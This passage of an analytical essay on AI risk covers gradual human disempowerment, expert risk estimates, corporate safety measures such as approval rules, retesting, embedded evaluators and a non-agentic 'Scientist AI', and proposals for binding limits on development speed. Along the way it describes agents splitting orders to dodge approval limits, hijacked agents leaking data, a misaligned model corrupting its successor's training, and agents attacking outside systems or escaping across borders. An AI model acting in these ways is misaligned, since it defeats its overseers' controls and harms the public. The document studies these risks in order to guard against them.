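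Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people spend all of an economy's income of 100. Later the economy grows to 1,000, and people receive 150 of it through investments and benefits. They are 50 per cent richer, but their relative power has fallen a great deal because most production now serves other purposes. If AI companies then bid up the price of land, energy and food until everything people buy costs three times as much, their 150 buys only what 50 used to, and they are poorer in absolute terms than they were at the start.

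Culture has had a similar safeguard, because ideas need people to spread them. A belief that destroyed every community that adopted it would tend to disappear. If AI systems wrote, recommended and repeated most of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading no matter how much it hurt the people who believed it. AI might also develop persuasive ideas faster than people could learn to resist them.

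States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given rulers a reason to educate their subjects and listen to them. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, compares a government funded by AI companies with one funded by oil. It says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is a poor description of Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent oil money on public jobs and services. Both are monarchies that tolerate little opposition, so they show that people can live fairly well without much political power. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, which suggests that a country's existing institutions make a large difference.

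Competition drives the process in all three systems, as in Hendrycks's story of the chief executive. The process can begin before AI can do the work, because students may avoid a profession they expect AI to take over. The shortage of trained people then gives employers another reason to use AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that once AI sets the pace of business, companies need still more AI to keep up.

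### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that these accounts leave out how people would react. Jedlička says Kulveit and colleagues include plenty of feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back. In their scenario, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise for and against AI, countries to adopt it at different speeds, and some trends to stop or reverse.

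People may also react to AI before it has the abilities they fear. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval caused by the expectation of very advanced AI. Such early reactions make a smooth, unopposed decline less plausible, but they do not make the future safe. Political conflict could result in strict limits on AI, or it could lead governments to believe that they need more of it to defeat their enemies.

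Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and stop the process, and answer that companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would weaken resistance. That could happen, but they don't show that this influence would usually outweigh opposition from people losing their jobs and political power. They concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

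*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that the slow pace is a protection. People may get no clear warning of a sudden takeover until it is too late. During a gradual one, they could study the problem and use powerful AI to help solve it, provided the AI was not severely misaligned. The post adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, since human leaders are often selfish or incompetent.

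Time helps only if people remain able to take back control. A city that hands its water supply to AI agents could take it back in the first year, while its engineers still work there. After 20 years it could still do so, but it would be much harder and more expensive, because the city might have to train new engineers, rebuild the control rooms and persuade voters to pay for both. Keeping a small team that ran the system by hand for one week a year would greatly reduce the added difficulty and expense.

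Another reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people will own the agents. If every agent does what its owner wants, the owners keep their power, and the danger is that a few people, rather than machines, will dominate everyone else. This would still be a disaster for most people. The argument is strong where one person gives an agent its instructions. It is weaker for agents that serve a company or a state, because the people nominally in charge may have little say. The British king, for example, cannot decide how to spend the taxes collected in his name.

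But the history of the monarchy also supports Jedlička. Groups that are losing power often fight to keep it, and English kings lost theirs through open conflict. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688.

Under the framework in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), humanity could also give up direct control of AI systems and still control the things it cares about. Similarly, a patient cannot direct a surgeon's hands but can refuse the operation, choose another hospital or sue. One way to measure the danger of delegating to AI is therefore to check whether people still have effective options like these.

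### The lack of a precedent

Companies and states have competed for centuries without ending civilisation. Their rivalry has caused wars, slavery and pollution, but it has also produced medicines and cheaper food, and people have often responded to the harm with laws and treaties. Anyone who claims that competition over AI would be different has to explain why.

The best explanation for the lack of a precedent is that human rivals have always needed living people. An army could not fight without soldiers, and a company could not make money without workers or customers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence limited the damage even under the worst regimes, and that AI could remove the limit for the first time. If they are right, we should not expect to find a precedent, because the conditions for such a disaster have never existed.

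There are precedents on a smaller scale. European states competing for land and trade destroyed many Indigenous societies, with disease causing a large share of the deaths. Societies suffered from this competition even if they took no part in it. But the colonisers wanted the land for themselves, and these cases don't show that AI agents would have similar aims.

A record without catastrophe is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war had been 1 per cent each year since 1945, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would still be about 44 per cent. And because human extinction would leave nobody to observe it, people would find none in their history whether the risk had been high or low. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, notes that some cataclysms in the distant past might have wiped out humans if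 they had happened today. These events show that extinction is possible, but not that AI is likely to cause it.

### How likely experts think it is

Estimates of the danger range from almost zero to near certainty. In 2025 Vermeer wrote that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0 to 10 per cent, while some people consider a takeover by superintelligence almost inevitable. That September, Dario Amodei put the chance of things going very badly with AI at 25 per cent. His figure covers more than extinction, so it does not directly contradict the forecasters' range.

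Larger, earlier surveys show how much the answer depends on whom researchers ask. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among specialists in AI risk and 0.38 per cent among "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The specialists know more about AI, but people who already fear it may be more likely to specialise in its risks. The superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolved within a few years, which may be poor preparation for forecasting as far ahead as 2100.

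Estimates of the risk also depend on how the question is worded. When Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5 per cent. A separate group was asked only about cases resulting from people's inability to control AI, and gave a median of 10 per cent. The second question covers fewer cases, so the estimate should have been no higher. The difference suggests that many respondents did not have a settled estimate.

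Experts who disagree moderately about each link in the chain can also end up far apart on the overall risk. Suppose one expert thinks a hazardous event is 60 per cent likely, and that each of the next four links is 60 per cent likely if the previous one happens. The overall risk is then about 8 per cent. If another expert puts each figure at 30 per cent, the overall risk is about 0.24 per cent. A twofold difference at each step becomes a 32-fold difference in the result. Both results are small partly because multiplying five uncertain steps tends to give a small number. This method also leaves out the gradual route.

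Some of the spread in estimates comes from different assumptions about what people will do. Suppose two experts agree that the risk is 20 per cent under present policies and 2 per cent with strong safeguards. The first assumes that policies will stay as they are, so she answers 20 per cent. The second thinks governments have a 60 per cent chance of adopting the safeguards, so he answers about 9 per cent. The gap between their answers comes entirely from what they expect governments to do, since they agree on how dangerous AI would be under either set of policies.

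## Safety measures for agents and the companies that build them

A company can limit what its agents do, control how they change, try to give them safer goals and let outsiders check its work. These measures all take time or money, and a company with strong rivals will be tempted to drop whatever slows it down most. It has more reason to keep measures that protect itself than those that mainly protect the public.

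### Limits on autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues oppose building fully autonomous agents because an agent that could write and run code without limits might override human control. They prefer semi-autonomous agents, which leave some control with people. Adewumi and colleagues accept agents that adapt their plans, but not ones that develop their own objectives without "responsible human oversight". They don't want this rule to expire, because some of their arguments would still apply however good the technology became.

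A ban on fully autonomous agents would be hard to define. Most coding agents already work within limits, so the effect of a ban would depend on how tight the limits had to be and whether an agent could change them. Under a loose definition, a company could give its agent access to all of the company's computers and still claim that the agent was limited.

Short of a ban, a company can require human approval for acts that are expensive, hard to reverse or dangerous to others. The manufacturer's purchasing agents, for example, place 1,000 orders a day. At three minutes an order, buyers would need 50 hours a day to approve them all, which is about seven people's work. If only the 4 per cent of orders above £5,000 needed approval, one buyer could check them in two hours. An agent could get round this rule by splitting a £12,000 order into three, so the company would also need a daily limit for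 each supplier.

People also stop paying attention when nearly everything they check is harmless. In a 2006 review of studies of hospital prescribing software, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Many of the alerts were irrelevant, so asking for approval less often may make people more careful. The manufacturer could check whether its buyer is still reading the orders by adding a few obviously bad ones to the queue and counting how many he catches.

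Limits on access work even when nobody is watching the agent. The manufacturer could restrict its agent to approved suppliers and let it read data from the factory's machines without controlling them. It could also give the agent an account containing £20,000 instead of access to the company's main bank account. The agent could then spend no more than that amount, whether it had made a mistake, had bad goals or was following a criminal's instructions. Mitchell and colleagues worry about such hijacking, in which an outsider gets an agent to send out confidential information and then uses it to harm the user and find more victims.

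Limits on what an agent can do weaken when employees widen its permissions to get a job done. The limits can also fail when agents work together. If one agent can read customers' records and another can send emails, together they can leak the records, even though neither could alone.

A company under competitive pressure would probably keep a limit on its agent's spending, because the limit protects the company's own money. It would have less reason to limit how many strangers its sales agent may contact, since that would reduce its sales and mostly benefit the strangers.

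### Tests after each update

If self-updating makes earlier safety tests unreliable, the obvious remedy is to test again after each change, but this gets harder the more often the agent changes. If a full set of tests takes a week and the agent updates itself every night, the results will always be several versions out of date. The company could instead collect the updates, test them together once a month and keep the previous version in case something goes wrong, but its agent would then be up to a month behind a rival's that learned every night.

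Even a perfect test result leaves some doubt. If an agent behaves well in 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). At that rate, an agent that performed a million tasks a day would fail 10,000 times a day. Showing that the failure rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble the agent's real work.

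Companies also need to test models before they are finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have often tested only the final version, shortly before release, and that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier. A badly aligned model could do harm while only the company's staff were using it, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor.

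Testing a new model before internal use would delay researchers who want to use it in their work. This could slow the company more than a delay in selling the model would, especially if AI is accelerating its research.

### Human approval before a model builds its successor

In a filing to investors on 2 November 2026, Anthropic said it had no plans to let Claude design and build future leading models without substantial human supervision and understanding, even if that became technically possible. 杨 (2026) reported in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, for the Chinese technology site DoNews, that the company was considering changing its safety policy to preserve human control.

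People could approve a new model's goals, its training data and the decision to begin a large training run, but it would be difficult to make sure they understood what they were approving. Suppose research agents make 2,000 changes to the training software in a month and the human team can study only 200. The team would have to approve the other 1,800 based on AI-written summaries or leave them out.

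Anthropic has warned that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up the company's work (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It plans to record critical development activity and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. The records would help investigators find out what happened, but the plan relies on AI to decide which events people should look at.

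Competition puts more pressure on this measure than on most others. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. A company that believes this can keep the formal approval step while gradually requiring the people who give approval to understand less.

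### An AI that predicts without pursuing goals

Limits and approvals would matter less if the AI had no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events without trying to influence them. Its world model would produce theories that could explain the data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

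Most language models learn partly by imitating what people write, and can learn to deceive by doing so. A Scientist AI would instead try to explain why people wrote what they did. If it read a thousand advertisements for a baldness cure, it might conclude that the sellers wanted money, without believing that the cure worked or learning to sell it.

The system would also keep several theories in mind instead of relying on the most likely one. To estimate the risk of an action, it would add up the risk under each theory, weighted by how likely the theory is:

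P(harm) = Σ P(theory) × P(harm if the theory is true)

Suppose a hospital's agent is about to delete some old files. There is a 90 per cent chance that they are duplicates, in which case deleting them has a 1 per cent chance of doing harm. There is a 10 per cent chance that they are the only copies of patients' records, in which case the chance of harm is 80 per cent. The overall risk is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 80 = 8.9 per cent. If the hospital's limit were 2 per cent, the safety system would block the deletion. A system that used only the most likely possibility would calculate a risk of 1 per cent and allow the deletion.

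Even a system that only answers questions could affect the world. An election forecast, for example, can change how people vote. Bengio and his co-authors would therefore have the system make predictions for an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect. Its training objective would also not depend on what happened after it gave an answer, so training would not reward it for making its forecasts come true. They expect more computing power to make the system safer and more accurate, because it would bring the system closer to the single best solution to its training problem.

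The paper suggests three uses for the system: helping human scientists, checking the actions of ordinary agents, and helping to build more capable AI safely. It sets out a research plan and does not test a working system. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit with about $30 million in donations, to develop the idea. By comparison, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, according to Mowshowitz. The funding gap matters because a checking system that understands much less than the agent it checks will miss some dangers.

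Customers may also prefer agents. Someone who needs a coat by Friday would rather have an AI order it than get a list of probabilities and have to order it herself. In a 2016 essay, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would beat passive tools even at learning, because agents can choose what to study and which experiments to run. Bengio and colleagues reply that people could use a Scientist AI's predictions to design experiments without an agent. But a programmer could turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out that action.

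Using a Scientist AI to check agents avoids much of the commercial problem, since companies could still sell agents. But false alarms would be expensive. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions a day, ten of them dangerous. A system that catches 99 per cent of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of safe ones would stop about 1,000 safe actions a day along with nearly all the dangerous ones. A company losing customers to a rival without such a system would be tempted to tolerate more risk.

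### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company has said in advance that it will strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has one for automated research. According to Zinner, it is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before.

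A doubling counts only if automation plausibly caused a substantial part of it and further acceleration seems likely. The company can either observe the doubling or expect it. A doubling of researchers' productivity is not enough.

Anthropic's account of where it stood changed over two weeks in 2026:

- **26 October:** it told investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
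- **2 November:** it added that it had missed one in this way before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- **9 November:** its report on the newly released Claude Mythos 5.2 said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain.
- **10 November:** it told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

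The last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. Including expected acceleration makes the threshold more useful, because by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the company has already done the research that caused it. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check. The filing did not name the models Anthropic had in mind or give the amount of acceleration it expected, and the company's redactions to METR's report covered forecasts for future models.

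Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to monitor its research more closely, do ambitious work on security, and test its models' alignment systematically. It pays outsiders to find flaws through bug-bounty programmes, and it wants its own staff to become better at defeating its safeguards than all the participants in those programmes combined. None of these measures in itself prevents the company from training a stronger model. On 10 November it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

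A company also judges for itself whether it has met its threshold, sometimes on weak evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. It relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) reviewed the case and agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. METR expected Anthropic to revise its report in response, so outside review can improve such assessments even when it does not change the conclusion.

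OpenAI's 2025 safety framework defined its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement as help equivalent to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI said that the models in its August 2026 update did not reach this threshold. Anthropic defines its threshold by the pace of progress instead, so one company could pass its threshold before the other even if their models were equally capable.

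Competitive pressure is unlikely to make a company abandon a threshold that leads only to more monitoring and reports, but a threshold that required a pause would be much harder to keep. Anthropic's governance structure would let its founders keep such a commitment even if other investors wanted to go faster. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust of people with no financial interest in the company can choose most of the board. However, this structure does not stop the founders from deciding to go faster themselves.

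### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge in response. Competition can therefore spread a safety measure, at least when it doesn't slow a company down much.

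Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR's team had started work. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms for two of them:

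| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people | Six people for four months | A team approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Subject | Risks from the company's models and research | Whether models try to undermine controls on themselves or their successors | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating |
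| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within agreed rules | A handful of models, their written reasoning, and selected tests and records |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about unreleased models |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI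 replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

The ban on publishing results about unreleased models is a serious limit, because Apollo Research expects some of the worst dangers to arise while a model is still being used only internally. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them. The public would learn only what Transluce found in released models, though Transluce can say whether OpenAI's restrictions significantly affected its conclusions.

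*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasised that Anthropic could not silence its evaluators, which is true of their conclusions but not of their evidence. METR could not publish most of the key evidence for its November report, but it had the right to say so and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Outsiders cannot repeat an analysis without seeing its data, and Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

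Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, for three reasons:

- **Independence:** METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it.
- **Staffing:** METR is too small for the job. Its study of Anthropic used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny.
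- **Authority:** Anthropic can take back any power it gives METR.

METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic's risk reports, which is some evidence that its judgement is independent. It could hire more people, but its lack of authority is harder to fix. A bank supervisor can order a bank to change, while METR can only advise, publish or leave. Even legal authority may not be enough if supervisors use it too slowly. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors about problems it needed to fix.

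Companies will probably keep some form of embedded evaluation, because it is cheap and helps them win trust. The public needs it most when the findings would delay a valuable model, but companies then have less reason to keep it.

### Preparing for failure

Preparations for failure include offline backups, manual controls, and staff who know how to work without AI. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that recovery and prevention may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure. For example, if a hospital's agents can change its backup records, one faulty update could ruin both the originals and the copies.

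In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread through the computers of Maersk, the Danish shipping company. It wiped nearly all of the servers that controlled access to the company's network. These servers held copies of one another's data, and Maersk rebuilt the network from one in Ghana that survived because a power cut had disconnected it. Keeping an offline copy deliberately would have been much safer than relying on luck.

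Backups restore data, but people also need to know how to work while the computers are down. After a ransomware attack in 2019, the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro was able to switch many of its operations to manual control because some employees still knew the older methods. Regular drills can preserve this knowledge after agents take over the work.

Drills in working without AI cost money even when nothing goes wrong. If a hospital pharmacy held one for a day each month and got through half as much work on those days, it would lose six days' work a year. But the drills would also show whether the pharmacy still had paper forms and whether its staff could do the calculations. Organisations also need to plan together, because ten water companies might all be relying on the same 50 engineers to run their pumps by hand.

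These measures also make gradual disempowerment easier to reverse, but they would do little against an attacker that destroyed the backups and killed or coerced the people who knew how to use them.

Companies under pressure are likely to cut recovery measures, because the savings are immediate and most years pass without a disaster. Suppose a hospital group spends £1 million a year on staff and equipment for working without AI, and there is a 2 per cent chance each year that its agents will fail for a week. The failure would cost the group £50 million without these preparations and £10 million with them, so they save it an average of £800,000 a year, which is less than they cost. If they would also prevent £100 million of harm to patients in such a failure, their total value is £2.8 million a year. That is well above their cost, but the group would still lose money by paying for them unless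 a law, a contract or an insurer gave it another reason to.

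## Agreements and laws to slow every developer

Many AI companies say they would slow down if their rivals had to do the same. Since 2023, researchers, chief executives and governments have backed at least five letters, plans and pledges relevant to this claim. None legally limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

| Document | Who signed or backed it | What it commits them to |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | More than 30,000 people, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio | Nothing. The signers called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
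| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,171 employees of AI companies | Nothing. They asked the US government to support work on ways to control the pace |
| Amodei's plan, September 2026 | Amodei, with support from the heads of rival companies | Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI made a similar pledge |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | President Trump, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee, with no penalties |
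| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines |

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the pause letter shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers wanted companies to spend the six months agreeing on safety rules that outsiders could check, and wanted governments to impose a halt if the companies refused. No major company paused, and no government imposed a halt. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He compares studying those problems in such weak models to studying human psychology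 by experimenting on bacteria. But companies could have written common rules and trained auditors without stronger models, and six months would have been a useful start.

The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that employees of Google and Meta also signed. The signers asked for the technical and legal means to slow down because each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to do so alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter is good evidence that many people who build AI accept this premise about competition, but weaker evidence that they would accept limits on their own work, since signing required little of them.

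Amodei's plan went further and called for companies to slow down straight away. He wanted this because AI was increasingly helping to build AI, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the internet by hijacking computers. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *AI* (Parekh, 2026) lists Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the supporters. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, disagreed.

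Rivals that agree to hold back their products may break competition law, and Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need the government's support. The US Justice Department judges many joint research ventures and technical standards case by case, so an agreement on the pace of research might be easier to defend than one on prices, but a company could still lose in court.

The White House Accord avoids this problem because it does not address the speed of development. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), the companies have until 31 December to form their safety teams and hire auditors. The Paris Call sets no common limit on risk. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (November 2026) lists the United States, China, Google and Meta among those that did not sign.

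### Whether anyone slowed down

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company slowing down. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and may postpone it again. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The article adds that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei describes the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

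Amodei wants the law to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days on the whole industry, but his own company, acting alone, adopted one of only 14 days. Because the same person chose both periods in response to the same danger, the difference is some of the best direct evidence that competition weakens restraint without removing it. However, this evidence comes from only one company, and Amodei says the 14 days may increase.

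The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that Anthropic is six generations of models away from losing control. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that loss by 84 days. On the same assumption, the waits Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by between 12 and 18 months.

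Even these figures are too generous, because Häggström assumes that no progress happens during a wait. In practice, researchers would carry on with the previous model. If the new model makes research *f* times as fast as the old one did, a wait of *w* days delays progress by only

*w* × (1 − 1/*f*)

| How much the new model speeds up research | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
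|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

A waiting period therefore does little to slow ordinary progress, in which each model is only slightly better at research than the last. It is more useful as protection against a runaway loop, because it would delay a model that could set off a sudden acceleration. Postponing the training run may have a larger effect, although Anthropic's researchers can prepare other improvements in the meantime.

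Häggström wants the leading companies to stop and warn the public, whatever their rivals do. Amodei rejects even a coordinated pause as infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### The reaction in Washington and Beijing

Parekh writes that Washington called the September plan a hoax. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act on it. But Trump signed the voluntary accord two weeks later. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that by late October, lawmakers and the White House had come to see the current AI leaders as a political liability. Amodei published his proposals for legislation on 30 November, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes their reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

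*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. OpenAI's leaders argued that companies should prove that their safety measures work before building smarter systems, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture".

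Regulatory capture happens when companies bend regulation to their own advantage. Suppose every new model had to pass £50 million of safety tests. The tests would add 1% to the costs of a company that spends £5 billion on a model, but they would take half the budget of a start-up with £100 million. Amodei's rules would partly avoid this problem because they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They could still protect the leading companies from each other, because a rule that delays everyone equally keeps them in the same order.

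Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent on the morning Amodei announced his proposals and the company's own delays, so investors did not seem to think slowing down would hurt it much, though share prices move for many reasons. A rule can also be good for both the public and the company that suggests it, as Bueno de Mesquita's account of firms trapped in a race implies. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, shares some of Sacks's suspicion but concludes that Trump is wrong to say AI needs no regulation and that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Steven Cohen of Columbia University similarly argues for AI expertise that AI companies do not own. Regulators without it would have to rely on the companies to tell them which limits were feasible.

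China and the United States have taken one small practical step. Around the time of a Chinese state visit in September, the White House moved to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help if an agent escaped across a border, but it would not limit what either country builds. In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation that would emphasise sharing the technology more widely.

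Amodei wants the United States and China to coordinate on safety, but he also wants to block China's access to advanced chips, chip-making equipment and foreign data centres. These controls could make an American slowdown safer for the United States by keeping China from catching up. But a Chinese official could reasonably see a joint slowdown on these terms as a way to make the American lead permanent. China might be more willing to agree if the United States offered to relax some controls in exchange for inspections, though this would give up part of the lead Amodei wants to protect.

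### How much a common rule might help

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, uses a model to compare voluntary restraint with a binding rule. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each divide their computing power between customers, research on more capable models, and safety research. When they race in the model, they put 50 per cent of their computing power into capability research and 5 per cent into safety. The period then lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

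Danger comes both from using powerful models and from training stronger ones whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge reduces both. The hazard at any moment is

λ = (*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*)

where *h* is the danger of the models already in use, *k* is the danger of moving forward, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. In the model, a year of safety research at the 5 per cent level cuts all later hazard by nearly two thirds. Going slowly means more months of exposure, but companies know more by the time they reach each dangerous step.

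A company accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the total hazard by enough. For a company in a race, the reduction has to be at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the rate at which they discount the future, κ measures how much arriving early helps a company win the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three companies, Gan sets *r* at 0.25 per cent a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, so the sum is about 8.3 per cent a month. Under a common rule, the reduction only has to be *r*, or 0.25 per cent a month.

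The requirement falls so far for two reasons. A company acting alone counts only a third of the hazard its own speed creates, since the other two companies bear the rest. It also loses ground to its rivals whenever it waits. When a rule delays everyone equally, nobody loses ground, and the companies together bear all of the hazard. Gan's formulas give these results:

| Arrangement | Computing used for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
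|---|---|---|---|
| All three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company almost stops, and its rivals respond | 35% at each rival | 20 months for the rivals | 57% |
| Every company must put 25% into safety, with no speed limit | 75% | 16 months | 53.6% |
| A common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no maximum delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

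If every company also put 25 per cent of its computing into safety, the common rule would lower the risk to 4.1 per cent.

When one company restrains itself, the risk falls by 18 percentage points, about a quarter of the reduction the full rule achieves. That would be a large benefit if the model were right. But the company has to cut its capability research to 0.06 per cent of its computing, which amounts to no longer competing and is a far greater restraint than a 14-day wait.

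The White House Accord covers safety work but doesn't limit speed, so the companies in the model keep racing. When Gan makes them do more safety work, they speed up, which offsets part of the benefit. Had they kept capability research at 50 per cent of their computing, the risk would have fallen to about 46 per cent instead of 53.6. The model probably exaggerates this reaction because it ignores the money customers pay. Only for that reason can its companies put 25 per cent of their computing into safety and 75 per cent into capability research, leaving none for customers.

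A 69-month takeoff period is close to a complete halt. Only about one chip in 1,700 would work on making AI more capable. Companies would still complete the takeoff because computing power in the model doubles every six months, growing about 2,900-fold over the period. It is doubtful that investors would keep paying for that growth while progress was so slow. A delay of up to a year is much more plausible politically, but it leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

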